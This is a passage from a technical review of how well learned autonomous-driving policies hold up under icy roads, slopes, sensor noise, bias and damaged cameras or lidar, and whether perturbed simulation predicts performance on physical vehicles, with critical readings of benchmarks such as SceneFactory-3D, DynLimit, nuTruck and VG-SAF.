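| IDM-17 (classical) | 68% | −1 | −18 | −46 |
| PDM-Closed-17 (classical) | 100% | −6 | −19 | −47 |

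*SceneFactory-3D* states in its abstract that passage drops by 18% and driving risk rises by 29% when the friction coefficient μ falls from 1 to 0.18. The 18% matches the result for IDM-17, which is not a learned policy, and understates the losses of the learned families, which range from 26 to 57 points.

The 29% figure does not appear in any of the results tables, and the introduction gives it as "up to 29%". The paper's evidence is easier to interpret for time to collision, which is the time until two vehicles would collide if both kept their current course and speed. At friction coefficients of 0.12 and below, the share of vehicles that came within 1.5 seconds of a collision rose for all 12 learned policies.

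The classical controllers may have lost less partly because they drove more slowly, averaging 11 to 12 m/s compared with 15 to 16 m/s for the learned families. A car at 16 m/s needs about twice the stopping distance of one at 11 m/s. PDM-Closed-17 receives no friction information and forecasts its own motion with a kinematic model, so its lower speed was not a response to the ice.

### Equal scores on the dry road, very different scores on ice

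The family averages hide large differences between policies trained the same way with different random seeds. The table gives each policy's passage on the reference road and its change at μ = 0.18, in percentage points.

| Seed | Normal roads | Varied roads | Varied roads with preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98%, −90 | 98%, −83 | 96%, −11 |
| 1 | 99%, −85 | 100%, −60 | 100%, −47 |
| 2 | 98%, −30 | 99%, −7 | 100%, −6 |
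| 3 | 28%, −21 | 53%, −45 | 48%, −40 |

Seeds 0 and 2 of the normal-roads family both pass 98% of vehicles on the reference road. At μ = 0.18, seed 0 keeps about 8% of its score and seed 2 about 69%. The nominal test could not have revealed this difference. It appears well before the road is icy: at μ = 0.5, roughly a wet road, seed 0 loses 34 points and seed 2 loses almost none.

Seed 3 has a separate problem. In nearly every run, one of its vehicles weaves at around 30 m/s and rolls over, even on the dry road. Its performance drops only slightly in the normal-roads family because it was already poor.

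The differences between seeds are larger than those between the family averages, so a researcher who trained one policy per method could have found that further training on slippery roads helps a great deal or barely at all. *SceneFactory-3D* also does not separate the effect of varied roads from that of extra training, because the normal-roads policies did not get an equal amount of further training on normal roads.

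Speed explains some of the variation. Excluding seed 3, the rank correlation between a policy's speed and its change in passage is −0.83, so faster policies tended to have larger drops in passage. One exception is the preview policy with seed 1, which drove 3.6 m/s faster than the corresponding policy without preview but had a smaller drop.

Slopes had little effect on most policies. For seven of the 12, no slope changed passage by more than about one point. The largest loss was 15 points, for a preview policy on the steepest descent, where its collision rate rose from 5% to 22%. The slopes were a much milder test than the ice, because an 8% descent reduces the car's maximum braking by about 8%, while lowering μ to 0.25 reduces it by about 74%.

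### Losses in the lane that stayed dry

The slippery patch covered only the closing lane, but vehicles in the open lane were also much less likely to pass. At μ = 0.18, their passage rate fell from 82% to 28% for the normal-roads family, from 88% to 41% for the varied-roads family and from 86% to 62% with preview.

Most of the loss comes from a rule of the simulation, not from a chain reaction in traffic. If any vehicle overturns or leaves the map, the whole scene restarts, and every vehicle that has not yet crossed the line counts as a failure. Collisions in the open lane rose only from about 1% to between 3% and 6%.

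Across both lanes, about 12% of the normal-roads family's vehicles failed by themselves at μ = 0.18, up from 2% on the reference road. Another 64% had neither failed nor crossed the line when a different vehicle ended the run. If all such vehicles counted as passes on both roads, the family's loss would shrink from 57 points to about 9. That count would be too generous, because some of them would have hit the overturned car or got stuck behind it. The true loss is probably between the two figures, but the results in *SceneFactory-3D* are not enough to narrow the range.

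The restart rule can also make a more slippery road look safer. For the normal-roads policy with seed 0, the loss is 90 points at μ = 0.18 but 82 at μ = 0.05. Zhu and colleagues attribute such reversals to fewer restarts rather than better driving in the closing lane.

The study also tested whether a lack of grip could predict a failure earlier than time to collision could. It compared the braking each vehicle needed to avoid a collision with the grip left over after turning. At μ = 0.12 and below, vehicles that needed more braking than their remaining grip allowed were 11 to 30 times as likely as the others to fail one to two seconds later. The risk was still 10 to 25 times as high when the time to collision was above 1.5 seconds, too long to have raised an alarm. These are correlations, but they suggest that a safety measure for slippery roads should take grip into account.

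### A preview that did not slow the car

The preview gave the policy information that it could not get in time from the car's own motion, but the benefit is uncertain. At μ = 0.18, the policies with preview lost 72, 13, 1 and 5 points less than the matching policies without it, so most of the average benefit comes from one seed. At μ = 0.12 and below, preview improved results for some seeds and worsened them for others.

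None of the preview policies slowed down for the ice. Twenty metres before the patch, every learned policy drove between 0.2 m/s slower and 1.3 m/s faster than on the reference road. The preview distance was long enough for the policies to slow down, since a car can slow from 15 to 7 m/s within 40 metres by braking at 2.2 m/s². The preview policies did slow down by 1.0 to 2.4 m/s before the steepest descent, so they could use the preview of slope.

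In an earlier test on other roads, Zhu and colleagues fed false friction and slope values to the trained preview policies. Values for a normal road lowered the policies' success rate by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points in some slippery conditions, so the policies used the preview to some extent. Setting μ to 0.3 everywhere was about as safe as using the true values. On entering a patch with μ = 0.25, the policies accelerated less with the true values than with the false normal-road values, but they reached it no more slowly than policies without preview.

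The training reward may explain this. The controller was rewarded for every metre of progress, so slowing down reduced its reward right away. The training patches were 25 to 70 metres long, compared with 140 metres in the test, and a car may often have been able to coast across a short patch without much grip. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

A commercial system has also slowed down and then driven into a hazard. In April 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo filed a recall of 3,791 vehicles because its software could let a car "slow and then drive into standing water" on faster roads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars*. The US road safety regulator warned that entering a flooded road can cause a loss of control, but the reported defect was the decision to drive on, not a failure to control a skid.

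### What the simulated tyres leave out

Zhu and colleagues verified that the simulator applies their road conditions to the wheels, but they did not calibrate the vehicle against a physical car. The simulated stopping distances agree reasonably well with the simple formula. Under full braking from 16 m/s, the car stops in 12.5 metres at μ = 1 and 66.5 metres at μ = 0.18, compared with 13 and 73 metres from the formula. The simulator multiplies every tyre's grip by 1.05, which explains part of the difference.

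The simulated tyre keeps its full force while sliding, whereas a real tyre usually loses some, so a simulated skid may be easier to recover from. But the simulated car has no anti-lock brakes, which help a production car steer while braking hard. These simplifications have opposite effects on the result, and nobody has measured which effect is larger here.

Friction has no effect in this simulator until a tyre reaches its limit. In one check, a car travelling at 17 m/s moved 0.6 metres sideways within its lane and followed the same path at every friction level from 1 down to 0.12. A policy without preview therefore cannot detect ice until a tyre slides, whereas a real tyre would first produce a small change in slip angle. The learned policies also have no memory of earlier observations, so they cannot build up an estimate of friction.

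Individual outcomes are less exact than the matched design suggests. At μ = 0.18, changing only the number of scenes run in parallel altered the results of 70 to 112 of 768 vehicles, although average passage moved by at most 3 points. The study covers only one road layout and one network design, and the policies were not trained on friction below 0.2.

### Lane keeping on snow

Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Iglie (2025), in *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, trained policies to keep a car in its lane on snowy roads in CARLA. They used adversarial training, in which a second network learns to disturb the policy. The car's commands combined 90% of the policy's command with 10% of the adversary's. They set the friction coefficient μ to 0.6 for training and 0.5 for testing, and added artificial snowflakes to the camera images.

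On 50 random routes, the typical distance from the lane centre (root mean square error) was 0.42 metres for a policy trained without an adversary and 0.34 metres for a policy trained with one. Adding memory of earlier observations lowered the error to 0.27 metres. A version without this memory that also received the camera image directly, and learned which parts to attend to, reached 0.23 metres.

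The adversary seems to help, but the experiment does not show that it helps with friction. Aghdasian and colleagues did not test the policies on a dry road, so their results cannot show how much performance the policies retained. Snow also made the lane markings harder to see, and better vision alone could account for part of the improvement. The drop in the friction coefficient from 0.6 to 0.5 is small, and lane keeping at moderate speed may never reach the acceleration limit of 4.9 m/s² that μ = 0.5 allows.

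They also tried the policies on a small robotic car, on an indoor track with oil patches. They report that, after fine-tuning on real driving data, the policy that used the camera image directly followed the track more steadily than the one with memory, but they give no measurements.

### Driving with the tyres already sliding

In drifting, the driver deliberately keeps the rear tyres saturated and steers against the slide. He and colleagues trained policies to do this in a simulation of a one-tenth-scale racing car. They then tested the policies on five levels of increasing difficulty, each of which keeps the changes from the level before:

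1. The unchanged car from training.
2. Starting conditions up to 20% off their intended values.
3. Vehicle parameters between 80% and 120% of their normal values.
4. Random errors in the car's motion and tyre forces.
5. Small continuous changes in tyre stiffness and friction during the run.

Researchers compared policies trained by reinforcement learning against a conventional controller based on a vehicle model and a policy that learned mainly by imitating that controller. The table gives the share of 100 trials in which the car completed its laps.

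| Controller | Circle, level 1 | Circle, level 5 | Figure of eight, level 1 | Figure of eight, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (all four versions) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Conventional controller | 100% | 68% | 100% | 25% |
| Imitation of the conventional controller | 100% | 17% | 96% | 2% |

All the controllers look almost perfect on the unchanged car. When the car is changed, the imitator does much worse than the controller it learned from, as the theory of compounding errors predicts. He and colleagues did not use domain randomisation, but they suggest that random actions during training may have had a similar effect by exposing the policy to more situations.

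A single finished policy might not achieve all the 100% figures, because He and colleagues picked a different stage of training for each level, although the success rates stayed high through most of training. The test also provides little evidence about icy roads, because the friction changes in level 5 are only about 0.1%, and the paper does not specify whether friction is among the parameters that vary by 20%.

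Drifting is also unusual because the tyres are always sliding, which makes it possible to infer the available friction continuously. The policies received the last ten observations, so they could in principle have adapted to the friction. In normal driving, a car approaching a patch of ice has no such information about the ice.

### Two benchmarks with dynamic vehicle models

*DynLimit* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests driving near the limit of grip in eight kinds of manoeuvre, including braking, slalom, stopping with different friction under the left and right wheels, and a curve where friction suddenly drops. None of the three systems it tests is learned. Two follow a path with simple steering rules (Pure Pursuit and Stanley), and the third adds a planner that chooses among nearby paths. All three receive the true friction, so the benchmark does not test how they handle an unexpected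 surface.

The most useful idea in *DynLimit* is to state how hard a manoeuvre is relative to the grip available:

```
demand = largest acceleration on the reference path / (μg)
```

A demand of 0.7 means that following the path exactly takes 70% of the available grip. In the plain curve, Pure Pursuit passed at demands of 0.5 and 0.7 and failed from 0.9 upwards, whether the friction coefficient μ was 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. Expressing demand as a share of grip distinguishes a slippery road from a manoeuvre that needs too much grip for the road. A controller can still pass at a demand above 1 by taking an easier path than the reference.

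Testing at only one severity can mislead, because a controller that fails at one level may pass at a harsher one. In one series of tests with uneven friction, Pure Pursuit stopped safely when each side differed from the average by 25%, left the road at 40%, and stopped safely again at 55%. Whether a run passes can also depend on a tiny margin. On one curve, Xiao and colleagues counted a run as a failure because the car's outline crossed the road edge by 0.09 millimetres.

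*Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planning for Distributed Electric-drive Trucks* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the car in nuPlan with a three-axle truck that can tip over. The resulting benchmark, nuTruck, includes seven planners. IDM and PDM-Closed are rule-based. Plan-R1 was trained by imitation and then reinforcement learning, and four versions of CaRL were trained in the truck simulation itself. The table gives scores with recorded traffic for five of the seven, using iterative LQR as the tracking controller for those that output trajectories.

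| Planner | Score without rollover risk | Score with rollover risk |
|---|---|---|
| CaRL, rear axle does not steer | 82.5 | 62.0 |
| Plan-R1 | 73.7 | 8.2 |
| CaRL, rear axle steers opposite to the front | 71.1 | 64.4 |
| IDM | 59.8 | 39.6 |
| PDM-Closed | 56.7 | 18.9 |

Plan-R1 falls from second place to last when rollovers count toward the score. This shows that a planner can avoid collisions in nuPlan's scenes with paths that would tip over a truck. It does not show that CaRL is the better method, because Miao and colleagues did not retrain Plan-R1 for the truck. Plan-R1's score recovers to 42.8 with a tracking controller that also tries to prevent rollover.

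nuTruck does not vary friction, and its tyre model would need changes before it could. The sideways force follows a curve with fixed parameters, while the driving and braking forces have no grip limit at all. On slippery roads, this would change the kind of failure as well as its frequency. With the truck's width and height, the benchmark's rollover threshold corresponds to a sideways acceleration of about 6 m/s². If μ is below about 0.6, a real truck with these dimensions would slide before it reached that threshold.

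## Noisy, biased and missing sensor data

A policy can correct a steering bias or a skid only if its sensors show what the car is doing, but sensor readings also contain errors. Whether software can remove these errors depends largely on how they change from one frame to the next.

| Type of error | Example | From frame to frame |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Each lidar range is slightly too long or too short | Changes independently |
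| Bias | The position estimate is always 20 cm too far left | Stays the same |
| Drift | A gyroscope's heading slowly turns away from the true heading | Changes slowly and can keep growing |
| Dropout | A camera freezes, or a detector misses a pedestrian | Often lasts for many frames |
| Miscalibration | A knock turns a camera by one degree | Stays the same, with an effect that grows with distance |
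| Timing offset | The software combines a lidar scan with an older image | Stays the same, with an effect that grows with speed |
| Weather effects | Fog weakens lidar returns and hides distant cars from the camera | Often last for minutes and affect several sensors at once |

Miscalibration and timing offsets put objects in the wrong place. A camera that is one degree out of line misplaces an object 10 metres away by 17 cm and one 40 metres away by 70 cm. If the image is 50 ms older than the lidar scan, a car crossing at 10 m/s appears in two places half a metre apart. (If all the sensor data are equally late, the effect is the same as any other delay.)

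### Why averaging removes noise but not bias

Suppose a car measures its distance from the lane centre ten times a second, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20 cm. The error in the average of n measurements has a standard deviation of 20/√n cm. A second car has no random error, but its position estimate is always 20 cm too far left.

| Measurements averaged | Random error left | Bias left |
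|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 cm | 20 cm |
| 10 (1 second) | 6 cm | 20 cm |
| 100 (10 seconds) | 2 cm | 20 cm |

When the second car is in the middle of its lane, its estimate places it 20 cm to the left, so the controller steers right. It stops correcting when the estimate reads zero, and by then the car is 20 cm right of centre:

```
measured offset = true offset + bias
measured offset = 0   →   true offset = −bias
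```

An integral term can remove the effect of a steering bias, but not the effect of a bias in the measured offset, because it brings the measured offset to zero instead of the true one. Stronger feedback only moves the car to the wrong position sooner. To find the error, the car needs a second source of information, such as a camera view of the lane markings.

Averaging also adds delay. The mean of the last ten measurements estimates where the car was 0.45 seconds ago, unless a filter uses the car's speed and steering to bring the older measurements up to date. A policy that receives only the current frame cannot average over time, so its steering jitters with the noise, and the car's inertia smooths out only part of the jitter.

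### Where a test can add errors

Corrupting the raw images and point clouds tests perception and planning together. This is the natural choice for end-to-end policies, but it requires a believable model of each fault and a simulator that produces sensor data.

For planners that receive an object list, as in nuPlan and Waymax, a tester can shift objects, delete them, add false ones or change their speeds. This takes little computation, but the pattern of the errors matters as much as their number. If a detector misses a car in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of missing it in ten given consecutive frames is one in ten billion. Real detectors usually miss an object for a reason that persists, such as darkness or a lamp post in the way, so gaps that long are far more likely. Deleting objects independently in each frame is therefore a much easier test than driving with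 a real detector with the same miss rate.

The ego vehicle's estimates of its own speed, heading and position can also be wrong. CARLA gives policies their route as a series of target points in satellite coordinates, which the software converts into positions relative to the car. If the car's position estimate is 3.5 metres too far right, a target in its own lane appears to be in the lane on its left. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reports that when a target really is in the next lane, TFv5 (the paper's name for TF++) steers aggressively towards it and ignores obstacles and other traffic. The paper did not test position errors, but such a policy could be dangerous with a poor position estimate even if its cameras work perfectly.

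Nguyen and colleagues made their next version, TFv6, less dependent on the exact location of the target. TFv6 scored higher than TFv5 but strayed from its route more often, because TFv5 had been using the targets to find its way back. Relying on the targets thus helps a policy recover from its own mistakes but makes it more sensitive to errors in the position estimate.

### Why a detection score does not settle safety

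During a 20-second drive with ten objects nearby, a detector running at ten frames a second has 2,000 chances to find an object. One detector misses three parked cars on the far side of the road for the whole drive. It succeeds in only 70% of those chances, but the car drives just as it would have with perfect detection. Another detector misses only a pedestrian standing 25 metres ahead, and only for one second. It succeeds in 99.5% of its chances, but at 15 m/s the car covers 15 metres before it begins to brake. Even if it then brakes at 8 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at about 8 m/s.

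In *Safety2Drive*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide 20 kinds of weather, sensor and object-level corruption for CARLA, each at five severities. They tested a camera detector (YOLOv5) and a lidar detector (PointPillars) at the middle severity in six traffic scenarios. They measured average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses cars or reports cars that are not there. The table shows their results averaged over the six scenarios.

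| Condition | Camera detector | Lidar detector |
|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| Snow | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Rain | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Fog | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| Strong sunlight | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Snow degrades the camera detector most and fog degrades the lidar detector most, which is a good reason to use both sensors. Results vary widely between scenarios. In strong sunlight, the lidar detector's score rises from 0.52 to 0.77 in one and falls from 0.91 to 0.36 in another. Each scenario has only ten versions, so chance may explain part of the variation.

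In one of the scenarios, a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road. Snow lowers the camera detector's score from 0.88 to 0.07 in this scenario, but Li and colleagues scored only the detection of cars. The result therefore doesn't show whether the detector found the pedestrian, the most important object to detect here.

They also ran four end-to-end policies in closed loop but report driving scores only on uncorrupted data, so their results cannot show how much worse a policy drives when detection scores fall.

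### Blank images in an open-loop test

*Bridging Past and Future* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) tests how its own policy, BridgeAD, performs when it loses its cameras. BridgeAD plans three seconds ahead from six camera images and does not receive the car's own speed. The test was open-loop and used nuScenes recordings.

| Camera images | Mean distance from the human's path | Collision rate of the plans |
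|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.59 m | 0.09% |
| Front camera only | 0.68 m | 0.22% |
| All blank | 2.76 m | 1.83% |

Blank images make BridgeAD's collision rate 20 times as high, but it stays below 2%, partly because the policy never has to continue from its own mistakes in an open-loop test. Most of the recordings also offer few chances to collide. Li and colleagues cite an analysis which found that 75% of the nuScenes validation set is straight driving without interaction.

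Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the test in closed loop, where a car without working cameras would probably leave the road at the first bend. They did run BridgeAD with intact images in NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that turns nuScenes recordings into dangerous situations. It collided in 76.2% of runs, or 46.1% with an extra routine that adjusts the planned path. These rates are higher than the open-loop rate without camera images, but the two tests are not directly comparable because the NeuroNCAP situations are also much harder than the recordings.

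### Noise in lidar ranges and object lists

Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, tested noise in closed loop in MetaDrive, a simulator that can rebuild recorded traffic scenes and let other cars react to the ego vehicle. Their policies receive 120 lidar-like distance readings with a 50-metre range, the road boundaries, the car's own state and ten points along the route. Keswani and Bhattacharyya added Gaussian noise to the lidar readings and ran 500 Waymo scenarios at each noise level.

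They trained the policies with reinforcement learning methods designed to limit a cost as well as earn a reward. Each time step in a collision adds 2 to the cost, as does each time step off the road. For one of these methods, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the mean cost per scenario rose from about 2 without noise to over 10 at fairly low noise levels. A cost of 10 corresponds to five such time steps. The increase does not necessarily mean five times as many crashes, because one long excursion off the road can add as much to the cost as several short ones.

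A modified version of CPO kept its cost below 3 at every noise level. A second network predicts how soon the next collision or road departure will occur, and the policy takes this prediction as an extra input. Keswani and Bhattacharyya found that the modified policy's commands varied less under noise, and they think the prediction stabilises them. But the prediction comes from the same observations, so it adds no independent information about the scene. More cautious driving may explain part of the benefit. Keswani and Bhattacharyya describe the modified policy as conservative, and without noise it reached its destination in 82% of scenarios, compared with 88% for ordinary CPO.

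The noise was also strong for a lidar. The simulator scales all readings to between 0 and 1. If the scaling is linear, noise of 0.01 is an error of half a metre and noise of 0.1 is an error of 5 metres. Automotive lidars typically measure distance to within a few centimetres. Keswani and Bhattacharyya note that they tested only Gaussian noise and that more realistic corruptions remain untested. Heavy rain, for example, removes some lidar returns and creates false ones close to the car, so its errors are not evenly spread around the true distance.

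*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead added random noise to an object list. Its policy controls acceleration during a left turn across oncoming traffic. The policy receives its own vehicle's speed and heading, plus the distance, direction and velocity of the six nearest vehicles. The noise had a fixed overall size of 0.05 across the list of about 20 numbers, so a typical number changed by only about 0.01.

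IGCARL trains a driving policy against a second network that manipulates the policy's observations. Random noise changed the resulting policy's output by at most 0.15, while the output of an earlier robust method sometimes changed by more than 0.2. If these values are fractions of the largest acceleration, 7.6 m/s², then 0.15 is about 1.1 m/s², which passengers would notice.

Fan and colleagues measured collision rates under attacks that deliberately choose harmful errors, so the rates are weak evidence of the risk from ordinary noise. They did not count collisions under random noise, which they expect to cause an unpleasant ride rather than severe consequences.

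### Damaged cameras and lidar on long routes

*Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (Tao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct closed-loop test of damaged sensors. The test used Longest6, a set of 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. Each route had one of eight camera faults and one of five lidar faults, both chosen at random and applied to every frame. The camera faults include mud on the lens, glare, motion blur, darkness and total signal loss. The lidar faults include a blocked sector, false returns from dust and the loss of distant points in rain or fog.

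Their policy, VG-SAF, learns to estimate which parts of its sensor data are unreliable. The program that damages the training data also records the damage M at each point, from 0 (intact) to 1 (destroyed). The network learns to predict an unreliability V that grows with M, and then uses V to weaken the affected data:

```
training target:   log V = log V_clean + α·M
weight:            A = t · exp(−η·V)
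```

V_clean is the network's prediction for the undamaged input. For most outputs α is 3, so V should be about 20 times as high where the data are destroyed. The weight A multiplies the network's internal features at each location. η is learned in training and is always positive, so a higher V can only lower A. The factor t represents trust in the sensor as a whole and stays between 0.15 and 0.85, so neither sensor loses all influence. If mud covers one corner of the camera image, the policy can ignore that corner and still use the rest of the image.

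The table gives the mean driving score over three runs of all routes. TransFuser also combines camera and lidar data, but its weights do not depend on an estimate of damage.

| Policy | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Fixed equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| Camera only | 18.4 | not reported | not reported |
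| Lidar only | not reported | 16.8 | not reported |

A second sensor doesn't automatically protect a policy. The policy that gives camera and lidar data fixed equal weights scores 14.7 when the camera is damaged and the lidar is intact, no better than the camera-only policy with the same kind of damage. Tao and colleagues explain that the damaged data corrupt the good data when the network mixes them equally.

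VG-SAF leads TransFuser by 10.5, 8.5 and 13.7 points. The scores have standard deviations of 5 to 7 points across only three runs, so the lead is most convincing when both sensors are damaged. VG-SAF was also trained on the types of fault used in the tests. If TransFuser was not, part of the lead could come from this training instead of the new weighting.

The comparison includes no run with undamaged sensors, so readers cannot calculate how much of its normal score each policy retained. A policy that drives better in all conditions would also lead in this table. The results also combine all the fault types, so they do not show whether glare, for example, is more dangerous than mud.

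How the policies fail seems to depend on the fault. Tao and colleagues observed that faults affecting the whole image or scan, such as darkness and motion blur, tended to send TransFuser off the road, while local faults, such as mud or a blocked lidar sector, led to collisions. On one dark route, TransFuser misidentified the gravel beside a bend as road and drove onto it.

Losing a sensor during a drive may also hurt a policy more than being trained without it. Nguyen and colleagues trained versions of TFv6 with different sensors and tested them with all their sensors working on Longest6 v2, a newer version of the routes. TFv6 scored 43 with six cameras and 52 with lidar added. The camera-only version had learned to drive without lidar, so a policy trained with lidar may lose much more than 9 points when the lidar fails.

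### Experts that know too much

Sensor errors also matter during training, even if the test uses perfect sensors. In CARLA, the expert that a policy imitates usually has access to every car's exact position and speed, including cars that the policy's cameras can't see.

Suppose the expert wants to turn left across traffic, the turn takes 4.5 seconds, and an oncoming car is 60 metres away. At 12 m/s, the car arrives after 5.0 seconds, so the expert goes. At 14 m/s, it arrives after 4.3 seconds, so the expert waits. A policy that estimates speed from images may be unable to tell 12 from 14 m/s, and then the two situations look the same but have opposite labels. If the policy learns to go, it will sometimes cause a crash. To be safe, it should wait in both cases, but the expert never demonstrates waiting at 12 m/s.

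Nguyen and colleagues modified an existing expert, PDM-Lite, to demonstrate behaviour that a policy with real sensors can copy. The new expert, LEAD, ignores road users and traffic lights outside the policy's camera view. It also brakes for nearby visible hazards without relying on an exact prediction of their path, slows down at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming cars as larger than they are when it turns across traffic.

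They then trained TFv5 on the same amount of data from each expert, with the same coverage of locations. On Longest6 v2, TFv5 scored 22.5 after learning from PDM-Lite and 34.1 after learning from LEAD. On Bench2Drive, where the routes are much shorter, the score rose only from 83.6 to 84.9. Both experts themselves score 73 on Longest6 v2, so the improvement came from demonstrations that were easier to copy.

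Nguyen and colleagues made the changes for hidden objects and for uncertain measurements together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the 11.5-point gain comes from handling sensor uncertainty. Either set of changes could account for most of it.

Adding noise to the training images does not solve this problem and may make it worse. VG-SAF learns from an expert that drove with perfect information, so the expert's path stays the same however badly the program damages the images. The training data show a car driving normally even when its camera is black. VG-SAF does learn to output greater uncertainty about its planned path when the images are damaged, and Tao and colleagues suggest passing this signal to a safety controller. To learn to slow down by itself, the policy would need an expert that slows down when the policy's sensors fail, much as LEAD does at night and in heavy rain.

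### Whether synthetic corruptions resemble real faults

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that real faults may differ from their simulated ones in texture, duration and spread across the image. Their faults last for a whole route, which is reasonable for a scratched lens but not for glare, which can appear suddenly when the car turns a corner. A policy that copes with constant glare may still fail when glare suddenly hides the road. Huang and colleagues' CARLA test froze the cameras for at most three seconds at a time. Neither test covers a fault that begins without warning and then persists.

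Sampling the camera and lidar faults independently is also unrealistic for weather. Dense fog affects both sensors, most strongly for the same distant objects. With independent faults, one sensor more often detects what the other misses, which favours policies that combine the two.

The tests also omit some faults. Neither Tao and colleagues nor Li and colleagues include smoke, which was the subject of a recall by the robotaxi company Zoox in July 2026. Real recordings, such as those in NAVSIM, contain genuine sensor noise, but only from the conditions at the time of recording. Tao and colleagues propose using Robo3D and RoboBEV, two benchmarks of 3D perception under corruption, as a step between simulation and real vehicles. These would add more varied corruption, but they measure perception, so driving tests would still be needed.

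The largest gap in testing concerns faults that leave the data looking normal. VG-SAF's estimate of unreliability at least tripled for 12 of the 13 fault types, but rose by only about 10% for a slight colour shift, the least visible fault. A camera that has slipped by one degree still produces sharp images, and a constant bias adds no noise to a position estimate, so a single frame gives the policy no sign of either fault. None of the closed-loop experiments with noisy lidar or damaged sensors included a slipped camera, a timing offset or a constant position error, although a position bias of 20 cm is enough to keep a car 20 cm off its lane centre for the whole drive.

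## Whether perturbed simulation predicts behaviour on a physical vehicle

A policy that passes a perturbed test has driven only a simulated car, and the simulator contains only the errors that someone thought to add. How much this matters depends on whether the test is meant to expose a policy's weaknesses, rank policies as they would rank on a physical vehicle, or predict how often a policy will fail on the road.

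### What each claim needs

Exposing a weakness needs the least evidence. Suppose engineers measure a 0.3-second steering delay on a car, and a policy leaves its lane in simulation whenever the steering is that late. If the simulator models the car's motion roughly correctly, they have good reason to keep the policy out of the car, and a few runs on a test track can confirm the problem. A pass is weaker evidence, because the car may have faults that nobody simulated. A failure can be a false alarm if the perturbation is harsher than anything that happens on the vehicle, as the strongest steering noise in the nuPlan test probably was.

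To show that simulation ranks policies correctly, testers have to run several policies both in the simulator and on the vehicle. A random ranking would match the order on the vehicle half the time with two policies, but only once in 24 times with four. Each policy also needs enough runs to separate real differences from chance.

Predicting a failure rate requires knowing how often each condition occurs:

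```
failure rate on the road = Σ (share of trips in condition c) × (failure rate in condition c)
```

A perturbed test can estimate only the failure rate in each condition, while the overall rate also depends on how often each condition occurs. Suppose a policy fails on 1% of dry trips and 40% of icy ones. If one trip in a hundred is icy, it fails on 1.4% of all trips, and if one in ten is icy, it fails on 4.9%. Checking the failure rate in even one condition on a vehicle takes many runs. After n runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Twenty clean runs are compatible with a failure rate of 14%, and it would take about 3,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below one in a thousand.

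### A controller that worked only in simulation

Wiberg, Wallin and colleagues ran four learned policies in simulation and on a full-size forestry vehicle (*Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). The vehicle, Xt28, has six wheels on hydraulic arms and weighs 31 tonnes fully loaded. The policies controlled its throttle, its steering and the position of each arm. On the physical machine, the throttle took 0.2 to 0.7 seconds to respond, the steering 0.2 to 0.5 seconds and the arms 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

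Each policy had to reach a target 25 metres away on flat gravel, once straight ahead, once to the left and once to the right.

| Policy | Training in simulation | Targets reached on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| A | No noise or delay | Only one usable run |
| B | No noise or delay, but a penalty for abrupt changes of command | 1 of 3 |
| C1 | Noise, delay and the same penalty | 2 of 3 |
| C2 | Same as C1, then further training on rough ground | 3 of 3 |

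Policy A scored highest in simulation, even when the simulation included noise and delay, but its score dropped sharply on the physical vehicle. It had learned bang-bang control, repeatedly switching its commands between extremes. The simulated vehicle still moved smoothly, but on the real one the researchers could hear the hydraulic motors struggling to build up and release pressure.

The perturbed simulation therefore ranked the wrong policy first. It delayed each command by a fixed time, and then the simulated actuator responded at once. It did not model the hydraulic circuits, so rapid switching had no ill effect in simulation. A longer delay or more noise would not have added the missing effect.

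Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, call this kind of reversal a "performance flip" and describe it as a recurring problem in racing. They recommend plotting how performance falls as delay and noise increase, and treating a steep fall as a sign that a policy is unlikely to transfer. The forestry results give this approach some support. In simulation, delay caused the largest losses in policies trained without it, so policy A's large loss was a reason to doubt it even though it still scored highest. But a satellite receiver fault spoiled two of policy A's three runs on the machine, so the evidence for the reversal comes from a single drive.

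Noise had little effect on any of the four policies in simulation. However, the machine's satellite receiver was very accurate, and the simulated position noise had a standard deviation of 5 millimetres. By comparison, a vehicle moving at 0.8 m/s covers 56 centimetres during a delay of 0.7 seconds. The result therefore does not show that sensor errors matter less than delay in general.

### From an ideal simulator to a more realistic one

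*DRL-Based Pose Control for Double-Ackermann Robots Under Actuation Uncertainties* (Zaim, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) uses a second simulator between training and hardware. The robot weighs about 100 kg and steers its front and rear wheels in opposite directions. It has to reach a given position and heading in an open area, which often takes several manoeuvres, as in parking.

Zaim and colleagues trained the policies in PyBullet, a fast simulator in which the wheels reach the commanded speed almost instantly. They then tested them in Gazebo, where the manufacturer's low-level controllers drive the simulated robot and add delays, limited acceleration and tracking errors. The table gives the share of attempts that ended within 10 cm of the target and 10° of the correct heading.

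| Training in PyBullet | Success in PyBullet | Success in Gazebo |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal actuators | 98% | 25% |
| Limited steering acceleration | 78% | 69% |
| Limited steering acceleration, half as many commands per second | 69% | 47% |

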